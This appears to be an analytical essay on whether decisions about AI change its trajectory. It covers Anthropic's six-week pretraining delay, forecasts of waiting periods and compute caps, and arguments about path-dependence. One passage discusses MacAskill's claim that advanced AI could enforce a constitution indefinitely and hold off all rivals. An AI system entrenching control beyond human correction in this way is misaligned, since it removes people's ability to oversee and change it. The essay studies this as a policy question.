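Other critics of the essay stress that a few moments matter far more than the rest. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If he had reported the attack as genuine and his superiors had launched, technology would have taken a very different course, though it is unclear whether they would have launched. But a history full of sensitive moments can still end in the same place, just as Beatty's marble settles at the same point wherever it starts inside the bowl. A nuclear war would have knocked the marble out of the bowl, and the critics would have to show that some decisions about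 AI could do the same.

A third group replies that the historical record comes from rival societies, each of which had to adopt whatever the others adopted, and that a civilisation that learned to coordinate would have more choice. There are some signs of such coordination. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mentions an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI research. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he also wants slower progress.

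Much of this disagreement about AI is about the past. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago answers that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used handcarts, though they could have pushed them without draught animals. Readers who think the Aztecs would eventually have used wheels for transport will tend to expect full automation to arrive eventually too.

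### A six-week delay

In late 2026, forecasters estimated the effect of one real decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and other safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

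Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, modeled the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. That is a loss of 5 to 7 percent of normal progress over the six weeks.

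The effect is small because nearly everything else continues during the delay. Larsen and Dean point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or researchers' labour, or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments with help from the models they already have.

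In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, describes two of the original model's assumptions that reinforce this, because postponing one training run changes neither. Computing power grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of AI progress. AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and judging experiments, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

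The model has recently been badly wrong about dates. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given this a less than 4 percent chance. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The model's dates also depend heavily on its assumptions. In ronbodkin's variant, AI gets better at judging whether a result has real value at only a sixth of the usual rate, which delays the date when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

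Changing one assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, while the delay shifts it by three days. An error about dates need not distort the estimate of the delay's effect, because it affects the forecasts with and without the delay in much the same way. But an error about how much a new pretraining run speeds up research would distort that estimate.

The delay may also be smaller than it sounds. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks training them further anyway.

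### What would make a larger difference

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several stronger measures. Anthropic has adopted the table's 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes making the longer wait law.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One company postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
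| The same, with a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Companies spend at most 15 percent of their computing power on improving capabilities | About a year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and reached similar figures. They explain that a waiting period causes little delay because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The cap has a larger effect because it directly cuts the computing power available for capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities, and the cap would remove more than three-quarters of that.

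How much a measure delays the first dangerous system also depends on who takes part. Suppose company A would build one in month 12, its American rival B in month 14, and a Chinese laboratory in month 21. Suppose also that stopping work delays a laboratory by exactly as long as it stops, and that the others carry on as before.

| Who stops, and for how long | First arrival | Who is first |
|---|---|---|
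| Nobody | Month 12 | A |
| A, for six weeks | Month 13.5 | A |
| A, for six months | Month 14 | B |
| A and B, for six months | Month 18 | A |
| A and B, for a year | Month 21 | The Chinese laboratory |
| All three, for a year | Month 24 | A |

A company acting alone can delay the first arrival only by as much as its lead. If it stops for longer, a rival gets there first. A binding national law can cause a longer delay, but in this example the delay is at most nine months. Any delay beyond that requires an international agreement or a larger national lead.

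The example probably understates what a national law could do. Lifland and colleagues argue in their proposals for US regulation that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and fewer ideas to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which speeds up research as AI does more of the work.

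A long pause might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives progress in the short run and that investors would not easily return after a pause, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. If that is right, the arrival of very advanced AI is easier to disrupt than Barnett and colleagues suppose.

### Safety, leadership and values

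The AI Futures Project agrees with Barnett and colleagues that people cannot prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers hold this view and want to postpone superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready. The two groups can agree that it will arrive whatever people decide and still disagree about whether decisions matter, because decisions may change other outcomes.

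One decision by a laboratory could change how safe the first very capable AI systems are without changing when they arrive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between improving its AI, safety research and serving customers. If the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in another. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works.

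Values and rules may be fragile for longer. In Drago's economic example, demand for AI tools that help workers is strongest while most people still have wages to spend. If full automation comes first, that market may never develop, so the order in which the two technologies arrive would affect which one survives.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the much broader claim that decisions made this century could shape civilisation for a very long time. The usual objection is that later generations undo what earlier ones set up. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could remove many of the causes of change, for example by enforcing a constitution indefinitely or by letting rulers live without ageing.

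The dispute depends on how often a settled order gets replaced. In the earlier example of a two-state system with a 10 percent chance of switching at each step, the starting state hardly mattered after ten steps. If that chance fell to 0.1 percent, the system would have a 99 percent chance of being in its starting state after ten steps and a 91 percent chance after a hundred. MacAskill's argument requires AI to make a settled order similarly unlikely to be replaced. Sceptics can reply that many rulers have expected their regimes to last for ever, and that an AI enforcing a constitution would have to stay reliable and hold off every rival. Nobody has evidence about such a regime, so the claim rests on an argument about what the technology would allow.

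### If Anthropic had not waited

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, one simple what-if is that Anthropic starts pretraining in November. This is a very small change, since November was the plan, but the reason for it still matters. If Anthropic's leaders had judged their security good enough, they might still have moved the 100 staff and adopted the 14-day wait. If they had seen no need for higher standards, they probably would have done neither, and we would be testing several decisions at once.

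The AI Futures Project estimates that dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days earlier in the first version. The leading company would change only if a rival were within days of it. The risk of theft might change more, because a more powerful model would exist sooner behind weaker security, but no one has estimated how much.

The largest effects could be indirect. Amodei hopes that responsible practices at one company will push others to copy them. If the announcement made a law that delays dangerous AI by a year one percentage point more likely, that alone would add 3.65 days of expected delay, more than the direct effect. But the announcement could also make such a law less likely by persuading legislators that companies can be trusted to slow themselves down.
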